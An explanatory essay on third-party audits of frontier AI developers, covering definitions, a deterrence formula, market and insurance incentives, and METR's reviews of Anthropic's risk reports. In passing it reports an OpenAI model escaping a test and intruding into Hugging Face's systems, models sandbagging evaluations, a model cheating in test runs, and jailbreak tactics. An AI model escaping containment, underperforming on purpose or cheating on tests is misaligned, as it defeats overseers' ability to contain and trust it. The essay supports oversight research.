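# Third-Party Auditing of AI Developers as an Incentive and a Source of Feedback

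## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body uses non-public information to systematically examine whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The developers are mostly frontier developers, the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a 48-author paper whose lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI.

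Frontier developers already test their own models and usually publish a summary of the results with each new model. A hospital, insurer or legislator who reads the summary has to take it on trust. It seldom gives the exact test conditions, and the reader cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help criminals get around the safeguards and others mean little to non-experts. Company accounts pose much the same problem, and companies usually address it by having an outside accountant read the confidential books and publish an opinion on them. Auditors call the confidence that such an opinion gives outsiders *assurance*, and they call the company they examine the *auditee*.

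### First, second and third parties

An AI company might claim that its newest model refuses to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. If the company's own safety staff check the claim, the review is first-party. They know the model better than anyone and can get a fault fixed quickly, but they work for the people who want to release it. A second-party review is done by someone with a business tie to the company, such as a consultancy under contract or, in the sense common in manufacturing, a customer who inspects a supplier before buying. A third party is independent of both the company and its customers.

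People disagree about whether a paid outside auditor counts as a third party. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study based on interviews and a survey of people who work on algorithm audits, reserves "third-party" for reviewers with no contractual relationship to the company. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, so it classes the big four accounting firms as second parties and journalists, academics and campaign groups as third parties.

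The label "third-party audit" has caused at least one public dispute. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, contracted researchers to examine its code and then advertised their work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, many in the research community objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees had co-authored it.

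Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly. An auditor whom the developer pays can still count as a third party, provided that strong safeguards protect its independence, and this is now the common usage for frontier developers. Reviewers without a contract have no obligations to the company, but they typically get little access to data or models, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. A contract gives an auditor more access, but also a financial incentive to keep the developer as a client.

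### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification, certification and audit

People use the words for what a reviewer does even more loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out that "audit" has been used for many quite different ways of examining software. The claim about the virus helps to distinguish them.

Evaluators measure or analyse something. For example, they might send the model 1,000 requests for help with the virus and find that it refuses 970, a refusal rate of 97%. Whether that rate is good enough is a separate question. "Evaluation" also covers studies of the organisation that runs the model, though in practice most evaluations test models.

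In red-teaming, skilled people try to get a model to help with a request it is supposed to refuse, by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces or presenting it as fiction. One success disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but a failure shows only that these particular people could not succeed in the time they had.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a specific commitment has been kept. If the company has published the 97% figure, a verifier might rerun a sample of the tests and check that the tested model is the one customers now use. The verifier doesn't have to ask whether the company should have claimed something stronger.

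In certification, a recognised body attests that a product or company meets a published standard, and buyers can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. Before anyone could certify the virus claim, somebody would have to write a standard specifying how to run the test and how often a model may fail it.

An auditor can use all of these methods and has a wider job. Besides checking the 97%, the auditor would want to know who chose the 1,000 requests and whether the developer's safety framework (its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds) called for a harder test. The auditor would also want to know whether any staff raised doubts before the release and, if so, who overruled them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires an audit to have formal access and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people who depend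 on the audit can act on it. Brundage and colleagues also want each auditor to state how much confidence the conclusion deserves, using four assurance levels, because a few weeks of testing can catch mistakes but will probably miss a deliberate deception.

### Auditing the model and auditing the company

A model audit of the virus claim would examine only the model and the filters around it. An organisation audit covers the whole company, including its other models, security, computing hardware and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company is the most important level of analysis because of the *abstraction error*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four forms of this error, and each could occur when assessing the virus claim.

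The auditor may have tested the developer's best-behaved model. Developers keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the company may be running a version without the refusals internally. The product may also change after the test. If staff relax a filter or connect the model to a new search tool, the 97% figure applies only to the earlier version.

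Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may answer harmless-looking fragments of it across several, or may help when it runs as part of an agent that takes many steps on its own. The danger may also lie outside the product. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, can run it without any of the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues point to at least two frontier companies that have already had research secrets stolen.

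To avoid these mistakes, they want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They include hardware partly because a large unannounced training run would still use many chips, and records of chip use could reveal it. Examining governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, since a document is easier to assess when the auditor knows who wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

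The argument is logically persuasive, because if a company has many models and changes them weekly, a finding about one of them cannot settle how safe the company is. But it rests on examples rather than a comparison of organisation audits with model audits, which nobody could yet have made. Some of the paper's authors also work for bodies that would be in demand if the idea caught on. An organisation audit requires much more than a model audit, including months of work, staff interviews and access to confidential files. It is also harder to replicate. Two auditors can run the same 1,000 requests and compare answers, but a judgement about a company's safety culture is difficult to repeat. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of a single system will continue, and ask the auditor to spell out what would have to be true for the result to hold for the company as a whole.

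Current practice falls far short of this. In their survey of outside assessment as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Most of the work covered what models can do, and little of it covered how companies manage risk.

### Who does this work, and whether METR has audited anything

Several kinds of body examine frontier developers or their models:

- Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, often under agreements with the developers.
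- Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US centre early versions of theirs, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
- Accounting, assurance and product-testing firms have long experience of audits and certificates in other industries, and Brundage named them as possible AI safety auditors in an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.
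- Academics and other independent researchers probe released products without asking permission, and they do it without settled legal protection, a gap that several speakers wanted closed at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

METR is a good test of the definition because in 2024 it publicly denied having audited anything. People had begun to see it as an auditor after it examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR replied that these had been informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect release decisions. Its access had also been too limited. Its GPT-4 testers could not train the model further to bring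 out hidden abilities, and they never saw the final version.

By the definition at the start of this section, METR was right that its work was not an audit. METR was an outside body and saw things that the public could not, but it had no standard to hold the companies to and could not give outsiders a conclusion to rely on. A developer that cited such work as an audit would have been claiming assurance that the work did not provide.

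METR's later work comes closer. It published a report on GPT-5 in 2025, with some redactions after OpenAI reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR defended the arrangement as reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". The same year, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company's own written assessment of the sabotage risk its models pose. The reviewers judged whether the evidence was complete and the reasoning sound, and whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it cut from the public version.

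Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level. They also concede that frontier AI auditing in its full sense "does not yet exist". These two statements are consistent because the review was a limited audit of one document about one kind of risk.

### From housing studies to the White House accord

The word "audit" came to computing from research on discrimination. Hartmann and colleagues note that government economists developed the first "audit studies" to detect racial bias in housing. Researchers later applied the approach to software. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed that a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, the first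 of its kind in the United States. Auditing methods lagged behind the law, and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, one of ten people interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, remarked that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

The proposals for frontier developers grew out of a further worry that companies in a race would cut corners on safety unless each could see that the others were not doing so. In a 2020 paper, Brundage and a large group of co-authors suggested ways for developers to make claims that others could verify, including third-party auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traces the 2026 paper back to that one. He co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, to work out how such audits should run and to advocate for them. It does not intend to become a large audit firm.

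Governments had meanwhile asked AI developers for promises. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test their systems partly with independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). But more than a year later, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

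On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord provides for four layers of control, one of which is an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's internal controls work. The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes President Trump describing it as "morally binding". In December the companies set themselves a deadline of the end of the year to hire the auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough that a company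 might satisfy it by hiring a firm to attack the filters on one model, or by letting auditors read its internal records and question its staff.

Supporters of third-party audits want them to give AI developers both an incentive to avoid lapses and a source of feedback. The incentive comes from a developer expecting an outsider to look for lapses and expecting to suffer for any that are found. The feedback comes from people with different expertise and no stake in the release date, who can tell the developer about dangers and weaknesses its own staff have missed.

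## The argument that audits change what developers do

The incentive argument for audits resembles the case for tax inspections. For AI developers it has six premises:

1. A developer can gain by spending too little on safety, or by claiming to be safer than it is.
2. Customers, governments and the public cannot tell when it does so.
3. An auditor with inside access can tell.
4. The auditor will report the problem.
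5. The people who receive the report will act on it, at some cost to the developer.
6. The developer foresees all this when it decides what to spend and what to claim.

If all six hold, developers will keep some safeguards that they would otherwise have dropped.

People with quite different politics hold versions of this argument. Brundage and colleagues start from the conflict of interest inside a company that both builds a model and decides whether it is safe to sell. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to make audits compulsory and to oversee the auditors. Other supporters prefer a market of private regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces this idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and to Dean Ball. Hadfield proposes that developers pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. The nonprofit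 Fathom has turned Ball's similar plan into model legislation. Under these plans, the government decides how safe AI should be, and competing private bodies check whether developers meet that standard.

### The premises one by one

Accidents are bad for business, so a profit-seeking developer might pay for safety even without an auditor. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses an economic model to examine how strong this incentive is. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, so the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

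In this model, competition drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend less than the profit-maximising amount, because it pays the whole cost of its extra safety training but recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Under Tsoy's formulas, for example, the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise total profit if it charges a flat subscription that captures half the benefit, the agencies do some safety training of their own, and the provider's training data carries over moderately well to their work (an exponent of one half).

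The assumption that customers bear the cost is fairly realistic. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, for which developers probably bear an even smaller share of the cost, since most victims would have no contract with anyone in the chain.

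Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has also written about the temptation to overstate safety. The previous version implied that Anthropic would have to pause or slow its work if a model crossed certain danger thresholds before strong enough protections were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models were below the thresholds. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though he is not a neutral judge. Competition adds to the pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead.

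The second premise is too strong as stated, because outsiders do find some things out. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test. But outsiders learned of the weakness in OpenAI's containment only after it had failed. Even insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, struggle to assess the risks developers pose. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", because developers restrict access to some of their strongest models and public tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

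Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. In the podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" in AI, which is how to make safety evaluations proof against deception. A developer could deliberately present only its best-behaved model, or the model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues concede that an auditor could easily miss a change as small as disabling a safety feature, and that nobody can yet perform audits at the two highest of their four assurance levels.

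Audits can change what developers do even if auditors don't catch everything, as long as there is a decent chance of detection. Tax inspectors miss plenty of fraud and still deter some of it. Fooling an auditor also usually requires several employees to keep quiet, which is why Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers.

The fourth premise may be the weakest under current arrangements. In most of the proposals that the Institute for Law & AI examines, the developer picks and pays the body that certifies it, which gives that body a financial reason to be lenient. Auditors in other industries have been lenient for this reason, most clearly in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Supporters can reply that the fault lies in the payment arrangement, which lawmakers could change, and that an oversight body could revoke a lenient auditor's accreditation.

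The people who hear about a lapse may also do nothing. A customer who wants a cheap model that works may not care about a danger to strangers, and has few other suppliers to turn to. CSIS reports that even large companies accept liability terms from AI providers that they would refuse from any other vendor. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, put little emphasis on selling to businesses, or even on releasing products. The usual reply is that a regulator can fine a company whether or not its customers care, but this works only where a regulator has that power and uses it.

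The last premise assumes that a company makes decisions like a single, calculating person. But a manager with a launch on Friday may not give much thought to an audit report due next spring, especially if another department would get the blame. Karnofsky gives some reason to think companies can overcome this. At Anthropic, he writes, once leadership has publicly declared a safety goal, anyone whose work endangers it meets friction, and missing it can affect performance reviews. An audit would need to affect somebody's job in a similar way.

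### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Each of these premises can be partly true, and a simple formula shows how true they need to be. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer an amount *c*. This is the net cost, after subtracting whatever the safeguard earns for the developer anyway, for example by preventing accidents that it would have to pay for. If the developer drops the safeguard, it saves *c* but risks exposure. The expected cost of the lapse is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the auditor sees the lapse, times the chance that the auditor reports it, times the loss that follows. A developer that cares only about money keeps the safeguard only if

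*c* < *a* × *q* × *r* × *L*

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Letter | Meaning | What it mainly depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Chance that an audit takes place | Who decides whether there is an audit, and who chooses the auditor | 1 |
| *q* | Chance that the auditor sees the lapse, if there is an audit | What the auditor may see, and what standard the auditor applies | 0.6 |
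| *r* | Chance that the auditor reports a lapse it has seen to people who can act | Who pays the auditor, and who is told the findings | 0.5 |
| *L* | Loss to the developer after a report | What follows from a bad finding | $50 million |

With these numbers, the expected cost of the lapse is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $15 million. If the safeguard costs $20 million, the developer drops it. If a change in who pays the auditor raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected cost rises to $27 million and the developer keeps the safeguard, even though the auditor is no more skilled and the penalty is no larger. The developer breaks even when *r* is two-thirds. It would also keep the safeguard if *r* stayed at 0.5 and the loss rose above about $67 million.

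The same inequality applies to exaggerated safety claims if *c* is the profit from the exaggeration. It doesn't apply to honest mistakes, because audits can't deter developers from lapses they don't know about.

Because the four terms are multiplied, the expected cost is zero if any one of them is zero. A huge fine does not deter a developer that can refuse the audit, and perfect access is useless if the auditor doesn't report what it finds. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of a report if the other terms stay fixed. But a larger penalty can lower the other terms, because it gives the developer more reason to hide the lapse and the auditor more reason to hesitate before reporting it. If the loss doubles to $100 million but better concealment halves *q* to 0.3, the expected cost is still $15 million.

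Tsoy also considers a regulator that audits the provider and enforces a minimum level of safety investment. The minimum never reduces total investment in the model, and a moderate one can raise the industry's profits, though a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and large enough fines, so the right-hand side of the formula is always big enough. The analysis therefore supports the first premise, but Tsoy assumes the third, fourth and fifth.

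### Rewards for passing

Audits can change a developer's behaviour in ways other than punishment. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how the market for used cars can break down when sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Brundage and colleagues expect the same problem in frontier AI, where a less cautious company can spend less than a careful one and still make the same safety claims.

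In a hypothetical market, a careful developer's system is worth $100 per user to a hospital and costs $90 to provide, while a careless rival's system is worth $60 and costs $50. If the hospital can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most $80. The careful developer loses money at that price, so it either leaves the market or becomes careless too, and the hospital ends up with the $60 system.

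If an audit costs $5 per user and only a careful developer can pass it, that developer spends $95 per user in all and can charge up to $100, while its rival can charge no more than $60.

This gives a developer that expects to pass a reason to invite the auditor in, whereas one that fears punishment would like *a* to be zero. Once several developers have invited auditors in, buyers may wonder why the others haven't. A contract lost after a bad report counts towards *L* in the formula, as a fine does. If the buyer requires a certificate, a developer that refuses the audit is certain to lose the contract.

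The certificate has this effect only while careless companies cannot get one. If the rival can also pass for $5, the hospital goes back to offering $80, and the careful developer has wasted its money. This can happen when the test is easy, when companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, or when they learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming safer. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that external audits need credible standards, and that industry-run audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They think a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives careless companies something to advertise.

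Even a certificate that perfectly distinguishes safer developers from less safe ones can fail to change what they do if no buyer will pay for what it certifies. A hospital will pay extra for fewer wrong diagnoses, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that thieves copy the model and use it against someone else. So market rewards work best for the kinds of safety that benefit customers themselves, which are not the kinds that most supporters of frontier audits worry about.

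#### Buyers and courts

Governments are a partial exception, because they buy a lot of software and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit before buying frontier AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and specify its scope and level of assurance. Private buyers could do the same, and Brundage told Kahn that he expected some large companies to demand audits. In product testing, manufacturers already pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify goods because people avoid uncertified ones. But a developer that doesn't sell to these buyers would lose no sales by refusing an audit.

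The law can also reward developers for being audited. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out a plan in which companies volunteer for checks by a licensed body in return for "a trusted signal" and more certainty about their legal position. The Institute for Law & AI reports that by 2026 a California bill to shield certified developers from some lawsuits had failed, while Connecticut had enacted a pilot. Under the pilot, the state may approve up to five verification bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July, would instead require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors.

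A legal shield meant to encourage safeguards can also weaken a developer's incentive to adopt them. If a certified developer no longer has to pay for some accidents, preventing them saves it less money, so the net cost of a safeguard, *c*, goes up. The audit then has to be strict enough to offset the weaker incentive. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

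#### Insurers and investors

Insurance looks like the most promising reward, because an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. An insurer could offer audited developers cheaper cover, or refuse to cover unaudited ones. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer might even pay for safety that its customers neglect. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street captures much of it. An insurer of many businesses that use the same AI model would be in a similar position.

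Insurers are mostly avoiding AI risks. CSIS cite a report from April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. CSIS attribute the insurers' caution to their inability to check how customers use and control AI, and recommend that governments license independent bodies to do these checks. An article in Fortune (2026) makes the same case about frontier developers, arguing that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks.

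The history of cyber insurance is a reason for doubt. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discuss, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and made only shallow, inconsistent demands about their customers' security. By reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably financed the criminals. CSIS reply that cyber insurers never had a way to see inside the companies they covered, and that independent verification would give AI insurers one. That is plausible but answers only part of the objection, because insurers competing on price could ignore good audit reports just as they ignored poor questionnaires.

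Better information would not make every AI risk insurable. Insurers usually spread losses across unrelated customers, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI, and much less with the uncertainties of building frontier models. Some supporters of this approach also have a stake in it. Kahn lists the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, among the funders of Brundage's institute.

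Investors could reward audited developers with better terms on loans and investments. An accident at one company can set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so investors have a reason to care about every developer's record. But this also limits how much one developer's certificate protects them, since the accident may happen at an unaudited competitor.

### Work done because someone will look

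An audit can also have an effect before the auditor arrives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may build stronger protections earlier. If so, the auditor may find few faults because staff have already fixed the others, and judging audits by the number of faults they find will underestimate their effect.

Karnofsky gives the best account of this effect from inside a frontier developer. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed the protections met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the evidence in one place showed the company where its biggest weaknesses were. Since then, when somebody proposes changing the filters or exempting a customer from them,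 colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He also believes Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to get around without a policy publicly committing it to that goal, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities.

This is one person's view of a policy he helped to design, and it concerns reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. Karnofsky calls the company's move towards external review "quite experimental". His account supports the idea that people work differently when they expect to explain themselves to a reader. It is weaker evidence about outside auditors, who might have a stronger effect because they can ask questions the company would not have chosen.

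A second difficulty is that Anthropic employs many people who want its models to be safe, and they might have done the same work without an audit. For a company like that, the net cost of a safeguard may be low or even negative once its own values are counted. It would then keep the safeguard even if the right-hand side of the formula were zero, and the audit would not be the reason for it.

One way to separate the two motives is to compare the work a company expects to explain with the work it doesn't. A general wish to be safe should improve both, while anticipation should shift effort towards the first. Karnofsky's description of Anthropic's security work looks more like anticipation. The policy focused attention on protecting model weights, and staff worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that as a result they neglected the many small, "unsexy"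 improvements that would have made the company more secure in general. If he is right, the commitment did change behaviour, but partly by moving effort away from other safety work.

He also found that a commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, as it was with the filters. The company understood the next set of protections to include defending its model weights against state-backed thieves, and staff had no realistic way to do that in time. The pressure shifted towards declaring that the models were not dangerous enough to need those protections. An auditor who enforced an impossible standard could create the same pressure.

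Karnofsky expects a voluntary commitment to have almost no effect on a company with little interest in safety, and thinks the company would probably abandon it as soon as it became burdensome. Such a company may prepare for an audit only if failing would have consequences, and may prepare only for the days when the auditor is on site.

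## What developers learn from outside auditors

Audits can't deter honest mistakes, but an outside auditor may still help by pointing them out. This argument for audits needs fewer premises than the incentive argument. The auditor has to notice something the company has missed, the company has to believe the auditor, and somebody has to fix the problem. But the argument also needs an explanation of why a few outsiders would notice problems missed by the hundreds of specialists who built the model and use it every day.

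### Why an outsider might notice

Outside auditors may raise concerns that a developer's own staff don't, and one reason is that staff feel pressure to agree with each other. A researcher who has doubts about a model a week before its release must raise them with colleagues who have worked towards that date for months. If nobody else seems worried, the researcher may keep quiet, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak. An outside auditor faces less of this pressure because they don't have to work with the same people afterwards.

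Developers' expertise is also uneven, and a company with many machine-learning engineers may employ few people who have designed a questionnaire, run a controlled trial or handled a dangerous virus. People also get attached to their own arguments. Someone writing the case that a model is safe enough to release usually knows the expected conclusion, and may stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support it.

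Finally, staff at one company seldom see how its rivals work, so an evaluator who has tested models from several companies has a better idea of which precautions are normal and which ones the company is missing.

Outside auditors have less time and access than the company's staff, and they may come from the same small professional circle as its safety team and share that team's assumptions. They can also lack the relevant expertise. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that AI would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, it did not investigate deeply because it knew too little about weapons and cybersecurity.

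An auditor can tell a developer a new fact about its model, point out a flaw in its reasoning, or compare its practices with those elsewhere. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes an example of a new fact. While measuring the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR found 19 test runs in which the model had cheated, compared with five for the previous version. METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous because METR had not looked for cheating in the same way each time.

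An auditor can find a flaw in a developer's reasoning without running any tests. In 2025 Anthropic argued that an earlier model, Opus 4, was probably bad at complicated schemes, partly because users could trick it easily. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that being easy to trick has little to do with being incapable.

To compare developers, an auditor must have seen inside more than one of them. METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about GPT-5, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It later asked Anthropic to confirm a similar list.

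A developer can usually check a new fact from an auditor by repeating the test. It can respond to a comparison by adopting the better practice or explaining why it won't. A flaw in reasoning is often harder to deal with, because rewriting the argument may not be enough and the developer may need evidence it doesn't have.

### A survey of sixteen people

The best-documented case is METR's review of the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An AI that could do the work of a large research team might advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than anyone could prepare for. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was "very low" because the model was not capable enough.

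Anthropic's usual tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. On one set of AI research tasks, the company had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule this out, but the model scored 0.613. So Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 of its technical staff about whether the model, with better software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. The staff said the model could not manage vague tasks lasting a week, although their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity.

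On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement containing an internal review of Anthropic's Risk Report, the survey questions, details of how the company had followed up on the answers, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR's finished *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

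METR's simplest objection was to the survey's answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been the same, even though a 40% chance isn't very low.

The staff had not agreed at first, either. In the original survey, three said that a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five but not the people who had given the reassuring answer. According to the company, the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. Still, an employee may find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague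 than to give it in a survey. Anthropic had also told respondents at the top of the survey that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the next danger level in the company's safety framework. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR counted the sample size as a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to about 17% of technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still measure only opinion. METR doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because it had run controlled trials on the question. In one, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR had experience on this question that the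 people who wrote the survey may have lacked.

Two objections went beyond the survey. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Second, it had looked only for full automation. METR pointed out that an AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the research direction, and that even then progress might become dangerously fast.

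#### What the review changed

While answering METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five people it had followed up with never directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not said.

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second assumed that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. The second is therefore weaker evidence than a review of a finished, amended report would be. METR published both in May and recommended that readers use the first.

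The expected corrections resolved two issues. Anthropic would make clear that one person had not answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements the survey had asked about. METR classified four of the remaining issues as significant and three as minor. The corrections made the account of the survey more accurate but did not improve the survey itself, and METR repeated its verdict that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

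METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An audit meant to inform a release decision couldn't rely on months of public use, because the model wouldn't have been released yet.

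METR also suggested that the next survey include an answer option for a chance below 1%, more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. It recommended tracking other evidence too, such as how quickly Anthropic's training methods were becoming more efficient.

### Two reviews that changed more

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. The second covered Opus 4.6.

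In the table, a significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim without overturning the main conclusion. METR also had a category for critical issues, which would overturn the main conclusion, but did not use that category in any of the final reviews.

| Report under review | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Agreed |
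| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Agreed, with help from weeks of public use |
| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

These counts are a rough guide, since METR decided what to treat as one issue, and some of the pilot's remaining issues were new. But it makes sense that the pilot changed most, because METR worked on it for about two months while Anthropic was still drafting, and the two sides went through several revisions.

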